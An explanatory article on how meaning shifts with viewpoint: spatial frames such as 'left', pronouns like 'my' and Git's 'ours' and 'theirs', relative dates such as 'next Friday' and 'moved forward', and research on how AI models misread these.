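Some communities avoid having to choose a viewpoint by using absolute directions for nearby objects, as the Tzeltal speakers of Tenejapa do with "uphill" and "downhill". Researchers disagree about whether this difference in language affects how people reason about space. *Semantic typology* (1998) found that how people in several language communities talk about small scenes tends to match how they handle similar scenes without words. In *Turning the tables* (2002), Li and Gleitman got both viewer-centred and absolute reasoning from English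 speakers by changing the landmarks around them, and doubted that language was the cause. Levinson and colleagues replied that those landmarks had prompted an object-centred frame, not an absolute one.

*Culture and Language Nativeness Affect Spatial Perspective Taking in Language Production* (2026) reports two experiments in which speakers' choice of frame depended on both their culture and whether they were using their native language. Knowing someone's first language is therefore not enough to predict which frame they will use in a second language.

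### Do people start from their own side?

*Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) proposes an influential account in which listeners first interpret a phrase by what they themselves know and see, then use what they share with the speaker to correct mistakes. In support of this account, researchers have found that listeners look at objects the speaker can't see, as though the speaker might mean them. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* reviews this evidence and adds that speakers under time pressure fall back on their own viewpoint.

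Critics reply that the tasks exaggerate the effect, for instance by making unusually heavy demands on attention. Wei, Wan and Tanenhaus (2024), in *Spontaneous perspective-taking in real-time language comprehension*, tracked eye movements and found that listeners took account of the speaker's knowledge without being prompted. Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020), in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, explore a middle position, in which people weigh both perspectives from the start. The argument continued in 2025, when Barr, Sirniö and colleagues reported that a conflict between perspectives disrupts a listener's inferences, and Samuel and Cole described how to remove or even reverse the bias towards one's own view.

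Much of this evidence concerns what the speaker can see, which is a different problem from interpreting "left". If one of two ducks is hidden from the speaker, the listener only has to notice that. As Ryskin (2014) points out, when both people can see two steaks, "the steak on the left" requires the listener to work out how the table looks from the speaker's side.

Dale, Galati and colleagues (2018), in *Interacting Timescales in Perspective-Taking*, argue that the first viewpoint to come to mind need not be the one a person settles on. Their model represents a person's leaning by a number x, negative for their own viewpoint and positive for the partner's. The leaning moves like a ball rolling over a surface of height

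V(x) = kx − x²/2 + x⁴/4

When k is 0, the surface has two equally deep valleys, at −1 and +1, and the ball ends up in one of them by chance. When k is 0.2, the height is −0.45 at −1 and −0.05 at +1, so the ball usually settles on the person's own viewpoint. Dale and colleagues then combined two such processes, a fast one tilted towards the person's own view and one half as fast tilted towards the partner's. When the slow process could influence the fast one, every simulated decision ended on the partner's side. This shows how a listener could be quicker from their own side and still consistently choose the partner's, as many of Duran and colleagues' listeners did, though it doesn't prove that minds work this way.

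### What one "left" tells a listener

Averages like these can help a listener guess whose left or right a speaker means, but a small change in wording can reverse the best guess. In Tversky and Hard's first experiment, 100 of the students who saw the man used "left" or "right", and 68 of them meant their own. In the second, when the question mentioned an action, about 69% of those who used either word meant the man's. In both cases, the best guess would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. The students were also describing a photograph rather than giving instructions to someone across a table.

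An even split can also arise in two ways. If half of all people always use their own viewpoint and half always use their partner's, a listener can learn which kind of person they are dealing with from one corrected mistake. If each person varies from one instruction to the next, a correction does little to help the listener interpret the following one. Duran and colleagues' listeners were mostly consistent, but the pairs discussing mugs changed viewpoint every few messages. A correction is therefore good evidence about the next instruction and weaker evidence about the tenth, particularly if somebody has moved in the meantime.

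Sometimes a listener can learn more from the situation than from the averages. If the person at the table can't see the robot and doesn't know which side it is on, a bare "left" is unlikely to mean the robot's left. It could still mean the person's own left or the car's.

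## "My", "your" and "ours": words whose meaning depends on who is speaking

A robot can tell whose left "your left" means only if it knows who "you" refers to. This is usually clear when the speaker and the robot are across a table from each other, but it becomes unclear when someone forwards, quotes or translates the words, or saves them for later.

"My" and "your" depend on who is speaking to whom, so "my side of the table" and "your side of the table" can be the same place. "Our version" also depends on who else is in the group. *He Said, She Said* (2022), a study of rewriting chat messages in the third person, notes that "we" can include the other people in the conversation, only some of them, or somebody who isn't there, as in "I need to talk to my husband. We might have other plans."

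A reader who knows whom "my" refers to may still not know which object is meant. If Ana says "my copy", she could mean the copy she wrote, the one she has open or the one she prefers.

### Git's two meanings of "ours"

Programmers use Git to track versions of their files. They work on branches, which are parallel lines of saved changes called commits. Suppose a settings file contains the line "timeout = 30". Ana changes it to 10 on a branch called "topic", while Ben changes it to 60 on the shared branch, "main". Ana can combine the two branches in two ways.

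In a merge, Ana stays on her own branch and brings Ben's changes into it. Git can't choose between 10 and 60, so it stops and reports a conflict. "Ours" is the branch Ana is on, so it means 10, and "theirs" means 60.

In a rebase, Git starts from the latest version of main and replays Ana's commits on top of it one at a time. The same line causes a conflict, but this time Git is building on Ben's version, so "ours" means 60.

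| Operation | "Ours" | "Theirs" | Effect of choosing "ours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge main into topic | 10 (Ana's) | 60 (Ben's) | keeps Ana's line |
| Rebase topic onto main | 60 (Ben's) | 10 (Ana's) | drops Ana's line |

Git's manual page for the checkout command explains why. A rebase treats the shared history as the official one, and Ana temporarily acts as its keeper, so she receives her own work as though an outsider had sent it. A 2015 message on the Git mailing list describes the rebased work as belonging to other people, "but you happen to be that 'other people' in this case".

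Eugster (2015), in *checkout*, added this explanation to the manual for users who didn't realise they were playing that role. The note says the two sides "may appear swapped", whereas Git's manual page for rebase says they "are swapped". Both wordings are defensible, because the meaning of "ours" never changes if it refers to the side Git is building on, but does change if it refers to the user's own work.

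In a longer rebase, "ours" and "theirs" can both refer to the same person's work. Suppose Ana made two commits, one changing 30 to 10 and another changing 10 to 5. At the first conflict, she enters a compromise of 20. When Git tries to replay the second commit, the value is 20 instead of 10, so Git stops again. "Ours" is now the 20 Ana entered, and "theirs" is the 5 from her second commit.

Some users run into the swap without typing "rebase", because "git pull" can merge or rebase depending on their settings. If Ana tells an AI coding agent to "keep my version", the agent therefore has to check which operation is under way. It should choose "ours" during a merge and "theirs" during a rebase.

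### A forwarded email

Suppose Ana, in Lisbon, emails Ben, in New York: "Send me the file by your noon." Ben forwards the message to an AI assistant and adds, "Can you handle this?" The table shows who each part of Ana's sentence refers to, and who it would have referred to if Ben had typed the sentence himself.

| Part of the instruction | Written by Ana to Ben | Typed by Ben to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
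| "me" (who gets the file) | Ana | Ben |
| "your" (whose noon) | Ben | the assistant |
| the unstated "you" (who sends it) | Ben | the assistant |

The middle column is correct. Ben's note doesn't change what Ana's words refer to, but in it he asks the assistant to do his part for him. So the assistant should send the file to Ana by noon New York time.

All three parts come from one sentence, so the assistant should interpret them all using the same column. Once it knows that "me" is Ana, it also knows that "your" means Ben's. A careless assistant could mix the columns and send the file to Ana by noon on its own server's clock, a deadline that nobody set and that may be hours too late.

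If Ben's note had read "Send me the file first", "me" would mean Ben in the note and Ana in the line below it. The email's header and layout show where one speaker stops and the other starts. If Ben pastes in Ana's sentence without them, the assistant has good reason to use the last column.

The same problem arises when voice assistants pass on messages. *Converting the Point of View of Messages Spoken to Virtual Assistants* (Lee, Zu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user, Joe, who says "tell Bob I love him". Most assistants of the time would have sent Bob the words "I love him". The team at Amazon Alexa collected 46,565 examples and built systems that change "I" to "he" or "she", and "he" to "you", so that Bob would hear "Joe says he loves you".

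When preparing the data, they assumed that an ambiguous "he" or "she" meant the recipient. That is usually sensible, but it would be wrong for "Tell Bob that Sam's here and he needs a lift" if Sam needs the lift.

### Quotation and translation

Quotation marks change whom "I" refers to. If Stephen writes "Adam thinks I will get good grades", "I" is Stephen. If he writes "Adam says, 'I will get good grades'", "I" is Adam. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) used such pairs to test four language models released in 2024. Its 1,600 multiple-choice questions were about "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow", and each sentence came with a background story that made either the right or the wrong answer more plausible. For example, a story about Adam boasting of his results suggests that the good grades are Adam's.

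Without quotation marks, the models interpreted "I" correctly 99% of the time on average. With them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged above 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89%. DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17% when the story pointed to the narrator. All four did worse on "you", and tended to follow the story instead of the grammar. The results for "you" need some caution because the sample questions printed in the paper reverse the answers for that word.

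In Turkish, "I" can refer to someone other than the speaker, even without quotation marks. One way of saying "Burak thinks I graduated" can mean that either Burak or the speaker graduated, and listeners decide from context. An English translator has to choose between "he graduated" and "I graduated". Another Turkish construction can only mean that the speaker graduated.

*Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman, 2024) tested five models on 156 such sentences. GPT-4 was right 88% of the time when context could settle the meaning, but only 55% of the time when grammar ruled out one reading. Guessing would have given 50%. As in the English test, the model gave too much weight to plausibility.

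Both studies used models that companies have since replaced with far stronger ones, and there is little evidence on how the strongest models of late 2026 handle quoted pronouns.

### When a model answers as the wrong participant

More of the recent research is about whether a model sticks to its own role in a conversation. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of AI agents, such as one booking a hotel room for a customer and one selling rooms for the hotel. Sometimes the customer's agent started to talk like the hotel's. Depending on the model and the type of deal, this happened in 5% to 70% of conversations. Models that reason before answering still averaged 32.8%. Requiring replies in a structured format cut the rate to 9%.

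The study counted role changes, not misread pronouns. But once an agent has changed sides, the other agent can no longer tell from "my budget" whose money is at stake. The usual measure of success, whether the agents completed a deal, wouldn't reveal this, because 93% of all the conversations ended in a deal and the researchers looked for role changes only among those.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an assistant named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that had stopped answering as Paul. The software sent Paul's description only with the first message of a session, though it kept the conversation history. In a reconstruction, 37 of 40 sessions failed after one or more automated check-in messages, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the description with every message. In one failed session, the model dismissed the user's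 message as a conversation with Paul that was "not for me".

The fault could also be invisible. After some of the assistants went back to chatting normally, Fraile Navarro asked them, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 answered as Paul, while all 17 in the group that kept receiving the description did. A user who tells such an assistant to "use your notes" may not know whether it will take "your" to mean Paul's.

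A model can mistake another model's instructions for its own. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, gave two copies of a small model different priorities for choosing a delivery service, such as speed or reliability. One copy could then read the other's cache, the internal record a model keeps of text it has processed. When the two caches overlapped, the receiving copy reported its partner's priority as its own in 49% of answers, in both models tested. Putting the partner's cache before the receiver's own reduced this to 5% in Qwen3-4B but only to 43% in Llama-3.1-8B.

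Ordinary text worked much better. Neither model made the mistake when the partner signed its message with its name. When the message was unsigned, Qwen made the mistake in 14.6% of answers and Llama never did.

### Several people in one conversation

Chat models learn mostly from conversations with a single user. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different users, so a group's messages had to go into a single "user" message, with names in the text to show who said what. Without those names, Ana's "my deadline" and Ben's "my deadline" would seem to come from the same person. In *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025), adding a second user's remarks made models worse even at the simple task of tracking what the first user wanted, by up to 7.1% for train bookings.

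The problem grows when an assistant has to remember a group's conversations for weeks. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems, which store conversations and look up relevant parts later. Some questions used "I" or "my", so the right answer depended on who was asking. On these questions, the best memory system and a simple search of the original messages tied for the top score, 46.9%. A popular memory system called Mem0 scored 20.4%. The researchers kept only questions that a competent search system had already failed, so everyday questions should be easier.

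Across all question types, most errors came before the model began to answer. The systems failed to find the necessary message for 41% to 79% of questions, and found it but answered wrongly for 7% to 24%. Storage can also remove any mention of the owner. *MemTrace* (2026) gives an example in which Mem0 replaced "User has opened their own car maintenance shop" with a note that began "Opened a shop which was a dream" and didn't identify the shop's owner.

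### Names, labels and buttons

One remedy is to replace pronouns with names before sending or storing the text. "Send Ana the file by noon in New York" means the same to Ben, the assistant and anyone who reads it next month. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) describes a memory system that does this when it stores a conversation.

But some pronouns have no clear replacement. When the annotators for *He Said, She Said* couldn't tell who "we" referred to, they wrote the speaker's name "and others". Names can also be ambiguous, because people share them. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put ten long conversations into one memory store. For questions about a speaker who shared a name with someone else, 54% of the prompts given to the model included a fact from another speaker's conversation.

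A wrong replacement is also harder to spot than the original pronoun. If software turns "my draft" into "Ben's draft" when Ana said it, later readers have no reason to doubt it. LycheeMemory V2 reduces this risk by keeping links to the original messages. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing the detail and working out the references only when someone asks a question. Its system scored 0.80 at identifying whom or what a question was about, and none of the eight comparison systems scored above 0.40. The comparison used artificial sales conversations and changed several features at once, so it doesn't show how much waiting to work out the references helped on its own.

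The safest record would keep the original sentence with its speaker, addressee and time. The speaker's name is enough to interpret "my", but "your" depends on the addressee. An email usually lists its recipients, but in a group chat or a meeting, software may have to guess whom someone is talking to. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025) tested GPT-4o on this task using transcripts of three-person conversations. The model did badly, tending to answer that the speaker was addressing nobody in particular. In one example, the speaker was looking at the addressee, which a transcript doesn't show.

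Buttons and menus need a consistent speaker too. "My files" is worded as though the user were speaking, and "Your files" as though the software were. Either works if used consistently. But suppose an assistant rewrites Ana's paragraph and tells her, "My version is shorter", above a button marked "Keep my version". The first "my" refers to the assistant, but the one on the button could refer to the assistant or to Ana. If she guesses wrong, she loses her paragraph.

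A designer can word every label from the software's side, so that "your" always means the user's, but "your" becomes ambiguous when two people share a screen or Ana sends Ben a screenshot. Labels that name the owner, such as "Keep Ana's paragraph" and "Keep the assistant's rewrite", work in all these cases but make the buttons longer. There is little published evidence on how often people misread labels like "your" and "ours". Git's developers kept "ours" and "theirs" and explained them in the manual, but the explanation helps only people who read it before they choose.

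## Relative times: "next Friday", "tomorrow" and meetings "moved forward"

Some English speakers who read "Next Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward two days" will turn up on Monday and others on Friday. They disagree about what is moving, not about what the words mean. In what linguists call the moving-ego perspective, people travel through time towards fixed events, as in "we're approaching Christmas". Forward is then towards later dates, so the meeting is on Friday. In the moving-time perspective, events come towards people who stay still, as in "Christmas is approaching". The meeting then moves forward by coming closer to the present, which puts it on Monday.

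As with "left", one formula gives both answers:

new day = old day + 2d

Here d is +1 if "forward" means the direction people move through time and −1 if it means the direction events move toward them, and the sentence doesn't specify which. Averaging the two possible days, Monday and Friday, doesn't help, because it gives Wednesday, the day the meeting was moved from.

McGlone and Harding devised the question for a study they published in 1998. According to *Moving beyond 'Next Wednesday'* (Feist and Duffy, 2015), people first read either sentences like "we passed the deadline two days ago" or sentences like "the deadline passed two days ago". Those who had read about people moving answered Friday more often, and those who had read about deadlines moving answered Monday more often. Without reading such sentences first, English speakers divide almost evenly. *Can co-speech gestures alone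 carry the mental time line?* (Winter and Duffy, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which 54% answered Friday and 46% answered Monday.

### Journeys, real and imagined

Boroditsky, Ramscar and Frank (2001), in *The Roles of Body and Mind in Abstract Thought*, put the question to 333 people at San Francisco's airport. Of those who had just flown in, 76% answered Friday, compared with 62% of those waiting to depart and 51% of those meeting someone. On a commuter train, 78% of passengers answered Friday in the first five minutes of the journey and 80% in the last ten, but only 54% in the middle. All of these passengers were on a moving train, so motion alone can't explain the difference. Boroditsky and colleagues suggest that passengers think about their journey at the start and end and about other things in between.

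People at an airport differ in more ways than whether they have just flown, so these surveys are suggestive at best. The same team also ran experiments in which they chose what people did. They gave 239 students a drawing of an office chair on a track. Of those who imagined riding the chair, 57% answered Friday, compared with 33% of those who imagined pulling it towards them with a rope. When 78 students rode or pulled a real chair, the difference disappeared (55% and 58%, respectively). Boroditsky and Ramscar (2002), in a later article with the same title, concluded that thinking about movement affects the answer but movement alone does not.

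Loeffler, Raab and Cañal-Bruland (2017), in *Does movement influence representations of time and space?*, found the same with a treadmill in Cologne. Whether the 198 participants walked forward, walked backward or stood still made no difference to their answers. They asked the question in English because, they note, it isn't ambiguous in German. Stocker and Hartmann (2019) reported that this is true of standard German but not of Swiss German. The usual standard German verb for such a change, "vorverlegen", means to move something to an earlier time.

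Feist and Duffy describe a study in which some participants took a literal Dutch equivalent of "moved forward" to mean earlier and others took it to mean later, but all took "vervroegd", which comes from the word for "early", to mean earlier. English speakers can avoid the ambiguity by writing "two days earlier" or "two days later".

### Wording, gestures and the day of the week

Researchers had mostly blamed "forward" for the split, though one writer blamed "moved" and claimed that "pushed forward" would be clear. Feist and Duffy tested this on 360 British university administrators, using nine verbs with either "forward" or "backward". Both the verb and the direction word affected the answers, and each changed the effect of the other. For example, "bring" produced more Monday answers with "forward" than with "backward", while "take" did the reverse. Answers leaned strongly towards Monday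 for "rush" and towards Friday for "carry". Only 20 people saw each combination, so the results for single verbs are rough, but the study shows that replacing one word won't reliably remove the ambiguity.

"Backward" is no safer than "forward". Feist and Duffy's British participants gave more Monday answers to "forward" than to "backward". In Winter and Duffy's first experiment, with Americans, 86% answered Monday to "backward" but only 56% to "forward". Winter and Duffy suspect that the two countries use the words slightly differently. An office with staff in both countries would do well to avoid both words.

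The answer also depends on who moved the meeting. Feist and Duffy asked 108 students to imagine an email about the change. 75% answered Monday when a colleague had moved the meeting ("she has moved forward..."), compared with 44% when the students imagined having moved it themselves ("you have moved forward..."). This fits the two perspectives, since people who picture themselves acting may also picture themselves as the ones moving. The sender and the recipient of the same email may therefore lean towards different days.

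The day on which people are asked also affects their answer. Medimorec (2021), in *The Effects of Day of the Week on Temporal Ambiguity Resolution*, asked 208 people in the United States about the meeting. Of those who answered on a Monday, 53% said Friday, compared with 71% of those who answered on a Friday. The rest said Monday. *To each their own*, a 2023 review, reports that people favor Monday or Friday more strongly the closer the day of asking is to that day. Perhaps the current day's name comes to mind more easily, or perhaps people are more prone on Mondays to low mood, which other studies have linked to Monday answers.

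Gestures can also affect the answer, but their direction depends on viewpoint. A hand moving away from the speaker also moves away from a listener standing beside him, but towards a listener facing him. Earlier researchers had found that listeners in both positions gave more Friday answers when the hand moved away from the speaker, so they seemed to adopt the speaker's viewpoint. Winter and Duffy got this result with a flat or pushing hand in a video, where 76% answered Friday after a movement away from the speaker and 35% after a movement towards him. An open palm facing upwards had no clear effect. People who liked the speaker seemed slightly more likely to adopt his viewpoint, but the evidence was weak.

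Winter and Duffy then tested speech against gesture, and speech had the larger effect. When the speaker said only that the meeting had been "changed by two days", the gesture made no reliable difference, and 87% of people answered Friday. So when the direction of a change isn't stated, people mostly assume a delay.

These experiments generally asked each person once, so they can't show whether an individual always reads "forward" the same way.

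### "Next Friday"

The Wednesday question contains a second ambiguity, which the answers don't reveal because the researchers asked only for a day of the week. "Next Wednesday" can mean the first Wednesday to come or the one in the following week. This ambiguity is unrelated to whether time moves. Some people call the first Friday to come "next Friday", while others call it "this Friday" and use "next Friday" for the one after.

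Suppose today is Monday 19 August 1996. "Next Friday" is 23 August for the first group and 30 August for the second. The table shows when the two readings differ and when they agree over the following days.

| Said on | First Friday to come | Friday of the following week, if weeks start on Monday | Friday of the following week, if weeks start on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 19 to Thursday 22 August | 23 August | 30 August | 30 August |
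| Friday 23 or Saturday 24 August | 30 August | 30 August | 30 August |
| Sunday 25 August | 30 August | 30 August | **6 September** |

Everyone agrees on what "next Friday" means when it is said on a Friday or Saturday, so two colleagues can use the phrase successfully for months before one of them says it on a Tuesday. On Sunday, the meaning depends on which day the week starts. The international standard for dates starts the week on Monday, but many American calendars start it on Sunday, which makes Sunday 25 August the first day of a new week instead of the last day of the old one. "Next Sunday" has the same problem from Monday to Saturday.

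With both ambiguities, the original sentence, said on that Monday, allows four dates. If "next Wednesday" is 21 August, the meeting moves to Monday 19 or Friday 23. If it is 28 August, the meeting moves to Monday 26 or Friday 30. A listener can probably rule out the 19th, because few people announce a same-day meeting this way, but the other three dates remain possible.

There are few good survey figures on how English speakers use "next Friday". The Wednesday percentages don't show this, because someone who answers "Friday" to that question may use "next" in either sense. *Instructions for Temporal Annotation of Scheduling Dialogs*, written for people labelling dates in recorded conversations, gives examples that avoid the phrase. In a conversation dated 19 August 1996, "Friday afternoon" is the 23rd and "Friday next week" is the 30th. The instructions also cover what counts as a week. August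 1996 began on a Thursday, but "the first week of August" runs from Monday the 5th to Friday the 9th, leaving out Thursday the 1st and Friday the 2nd.

"Friday 30 August" is unambiguous. It is also better than "the 30th" alone, because if the writer has miscounted, the weekday and the date won't match and the reader may notice.

### "Tomorrow" after midnight and across time zones

At 00:30 on Tuesday, someone who hasn't yet gone to bed tells their phone, "Wake me at seven tomorrow morning." The speaker almost certainly wants the alarm to ring in six and a half hours, although by the calendar "tomorrow" is Wednesday, which would put the alarm thirty and a half hours away. Kaplan's rule that "tomorrow" means the day after the day of speaking still holds in a way, because for this person it is Monday until they have slept.

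The hour is only a partial guide to what "tomorrow" means. At 00:30 most people awake are still up from the day before, but at 05:00 many have just got up, and for them "tomorrow" is Wednesday. Ruling out times that have already passed doesn't help either, because both possible alarm times are still ahead. iPhone users have reported that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, asks after midnight which day they mean. That seems right for an alarm, since oversleeping is much worse than having to answer a short question. An assistant that doesn't ask could reply "Alarm set for 7 am today, six and a half hours from now" instead of the ambiguous "Alarm set for tomorrow", so that a sleepy user can catch a mistake.

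Time zones can put two people on different days, just as staying up late can. Suppose Ben, in New York, writes to Ana, in Lisbon, at 9 pm on Monday, "Call me at nine tomorrow." It is already 2 am on Tuesday in Lisbon, and Ana reads the message at breakfast. "Tomorrow" means Tuesday if she counts from Ben's Monday, or Wednesday if she counts from her own Tuesday. "Nine" could be 9 am in New York, which is 2 pm in Lisbon, or 9 am in Lisbon if Ben already converted it for her, so Ben could mean any of four times.

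"Tomorrow" is less ambiguous than "nine", though. It depends on the writer's context, as "my" does, so Ana has good reason to choose Tuesday. No such rule covers "nine", but Ben more likely means his own time, particularly since he will be on the call and 9 am in Lisbon is 4 am for him.

Software adds a third clock, the server's. Many servers run on Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is four hours ahead of New York in summer, so from 8 pm to midnight in New York, the server's date is already the next day's. During those hours, a program that counts "tomorrow" from the server's date will be a day late for a user in New York, and a developer who tests it only in the morning will miss the error.

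### How software turns a phrase into a date

To interpret a phrase such as "next Friday", a program has to detect it, choose a reference time to count from, calculate a date and check the result against the context. *An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution* (Wiebe, O'Hara and colleagues, 1997) describes an early system that used hand-written rules to do this in Spanish conversations between two people trying to arrange a meeting.

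Even detecting times could be hard. The Spanish phrase "doce a dos" can mean "twelve to two", "the twelfth to the second" or "the twelfth at two". The first meaning is the most likely if someone has just suggested meeting at twelve, so the system kept a list of all the times the speakers had mentioned.

It then tried several reference times and scored the results. It counted "tomorrow" and "last week" from the day of the conversation, with a score of 0.9. It could also count a weekday on its own from that day, with a score of 0.4. In a conversation on Monday 19 August, "How about Wednesday at 2?" therefore became 2 pm on Wednesday 21 August. The system could instead count the weekday from a date someone had already mentioned, with a score of up to 0.6 and lower scores for earlier mentions. If one speaker had just proposed Monday 26 August, the same question would normally give Wednesday the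 28th. The system then lowered the score of any answer that clashed with the rest of the conversation, and chose the answer with the highest score.

On new conversations modelled on phone calls between strangers, the system filled in 81% of the date and time details correctly. With no rules, it would have scored 43%, because the correct answer for many details was a blank. On face-to-face conversations between people who knew each other, the figures were 69% and 29%. The speakers mostly stayed close to what had just been said, although Wiebe and colleagues had expected to need a model of how conversations are organised. For more than 95% of the 215 phrases that depended on an earlier time, the last time mentioned was a suitable one to count from.

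The rules ignored tense, so they would have put the Wednesday in "I saw her on Wednesday" in the future. They also relied on a calendar function named "next", which returned the first matching day after the reference date. This was sensible for a plain "Wednesday", but a programmer who passes a user's "next Friday" straight to such a function assumes the user means the nearest Friday, perhaps without realising that some people mean a later one. The journal version of *An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution* is more careful, recording "next" as a separate detail and marking a plain "Thursday" as only partly determined.

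### Models that know the date and don't use it

A language model can do all of this without hand-written rules, but it has no clock, so it must get the current date from its input text or from a tool. Researchers have therefore tested whether models can track the current time as it changes and whether they act on it.

Language models can follow a change in what counts as "now", at least roughly. In *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four models a timeline with the names removed, told them what year it was "now", and asked them to rate how close various events were, from 0 to 1. When "now" moved along the timeline, the ratings moved with it, peaking at the present and falling off on either side. Some models' ratings became erratic beyond about 50 years. The test measured distance in years and didn't involve instructions, so it is weak evidence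 of how models interpret "next Friday".

Acting on the time was harder. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that had looked something up earlier in a conversation and then received another question about it. An agent should look up a share price again after an hour, but not the radius of the Earth. The researchers asked people what the agent should do after gaps of different lengths, kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement, and compared the choices of 18 models.

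On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the best model scored just over 55% when messages had no timestamps, and no model reached 65% when they did. The models seldom used the timestamps. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from the Qwen3 models, which the researchers could read, contained one. Models in general were more likely to repeat a lookup when the conversation had more turns, as though they were judging elapsed time by the number of turns. Telling them to be aware of the time elapsed had little or no effect. Detailed examples helped a few of the stronger reasoning models, and training on the task greatly improved several small models.

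Companies have since replaced most of those models, but the problem persisted in November 2026. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a user returns to an old conversation. In one case, a user had booked a health check for 6 May, and the agent had notes on preparing for it. The user returned on 5 June and asked how to plan the evening. The notes didn't record whether the user had gone to the appointment. A good answer would suggest a quiet evening or ask which event the user had in mind, and wouldn't tell the user to fast for an appointment scheduled for a month earlier.

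Su and colleagues collected 346 answers that were given after the event's date and had readable reasoning. In all of them, the agent had checked a clock or received the date, and in 342 it noted in its reasoning that the event's date had passed. Yet in 120 answers the agent still treated the event as upcoming. In 116 of those, about a third of all the answers, it had noted that the date had passed but still helped the user prepare for the event.

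Models varied widely around that average. The mismatch appeared in 58 of 87 answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 53 of 88 from Qwen3.5, but in only 5 of 87 from hy3. It appeared in none of the 84 answers from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so developers seem able to fix the fault. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the mismatch, because all four models scored at least 69 out of 70 on a separate test of plain date questions. The study used invented conversations in Chinese and included none of the leading American models, so it doesn't show how those would do.

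The agents made fewer errors when they were given more of the answer. In 118 matched pairs, 71 answers treated a past event as upcoming when the agent was left to check a clock, compared with 28 when the user's message included the current date. Some of that improvement came from a fifth model, which showed no reasoning and almost never checked the clock. A note that also stated whether the event's date had passed reduced the errors from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. The agents also made no such errors when the user named the date from which they should answer.

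However, the note led to a different mistake. More than half of the answers that followed it used wording associated with a finished event, although nothing on record showed that the user had gone. A program counted these answers by matching words, so the count will have included some that were properly hedged. Still, "the date has passed" does not imply "it happened", and an agent that confuses the two may congratulate someone on an exam they missed.

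### Why stored notes need dates

Besides the booking, the notes in that experiment recorded the user's earlier plan to rest "tonight" and continue the preparations the next day. A month later, one agent repeated this as advice, as if "tonight" meant the night of the new question. Su and colleagues suspect that some of the errors occur because agents interpret such words relative to the new date. They connect this to the results for agents that received a clock reading automatically, whose errors rose from 18 to 30 of 93 as the gap grew from one month to four. That link is doubtful, because "tonight" is just as wrong after one month as after four.

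Suppose an assistant saves the note "User saw the dentist yesterday" on 19 August 1996. If it reads the note on 5 September and counts from that day, it will place the visit on 4 September, and the date will change again whenever it reads the note on a different day. The note "User saw the dentist on 18 August 1996" gives the same date no matter when the assistant reads it. In 1997, Wiebe and colleagues gave converting relative dates to full ones as one use for their system, since it would let a program enter dates from memos and meeting notes uniformly in a database.

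The best time to convert the phrase to a date is when the assistant saves the note, because the reference time is still known. But if the user said "yesterday" at 00:30, or "next Friday" on a Tuesday, the assistant may write down a date that is a day or a week off. Later readers may not notice the mistake unless the note also keeps the user's original words, with the time and time zone in which the user said them.

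An assistant shouldn't convert every relative time to a fixed date. If a user says "remind me the day before the exam", the reference time is the exam, not the moment of speaking. An assistant that stores "29 August" will send the reminder on the wrong day if the university moves the exam. It should instead store "one day before the exam" and work out the date from the exam's current date. If the university announces only that the exam has been "moved forward two days", the assistant will have to find out whether that means earlier or later.

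## How language and vision models read left, right, front and behind

Suppose someone photographs the toy car from the south side of the table, with its bonnet pointing to the right of the picture, and asks an AI model whether the ball is on the car's left. The model has to find the car, judge which way it faces, decide whose left the question refers to, and convert that direction into a place in the picture. Here the car's own left is the side away from the camera, so a ball on that side would appear beyond the car. If the car faced the camera, its left would be on the right of the picture.

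A question about the photographer's left takes fewer steps than one about the car's own left. The model only has to find the two objects and check which is further left in the picture, whichever way the car faces. Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, are much better at this task. To find out which step goes wrong when the question is about the car's own left, researchers use tests that do some of the steps for the model.

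### A ball that circles a car

Zhang and colleagues introduced the COMFORT test in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, released in 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025. In its computer-drawn scenes, a ball circles an object in steps of 10 degrees, giving 36 pictures per scene. The object is either another ball or one of ten things with a clear front, such as a car, a dog or a sofa. When the object has a clear front, it faces right or left and a woman stands nearby, always facing the right of the picture, so the camera's left is never the same as hers or the object's.

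The researchers asked nine models yes-or-no questions such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?", both on their own and with an opening that named the camera's, the woman's or the car's viewpoint. Answers to the plain question show which frame a model chooses. When the question names the viewpoint, the model only has to judge which way things face and convert the direction.

Counting correct answers can mislead, because some models said yes to almost everything, and a model that always says yes scores 47.2%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how confident each model was in "yes" as the ball went round. For "left", confidence should be highest when the ball is exactly to the left, halfway when it is straight in front or behind, and lowest when it is on the right. If θ is the angle between the ball and exact left, the ideal confidence is

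(1 + cos θ) / 2

This gives 1 at 0°, 0.75 at 60°, 0.5 at 90° and 0 at 180°. To correct for models' tendency to say yes, the researchers rescaled each model's confidence to run from 0 at its lowest to 1 at its highest. The error is the typical gap between the model's curve and the ideal one, with large gaps counting more. A perfect model would score 0, and random answers scored about 46.

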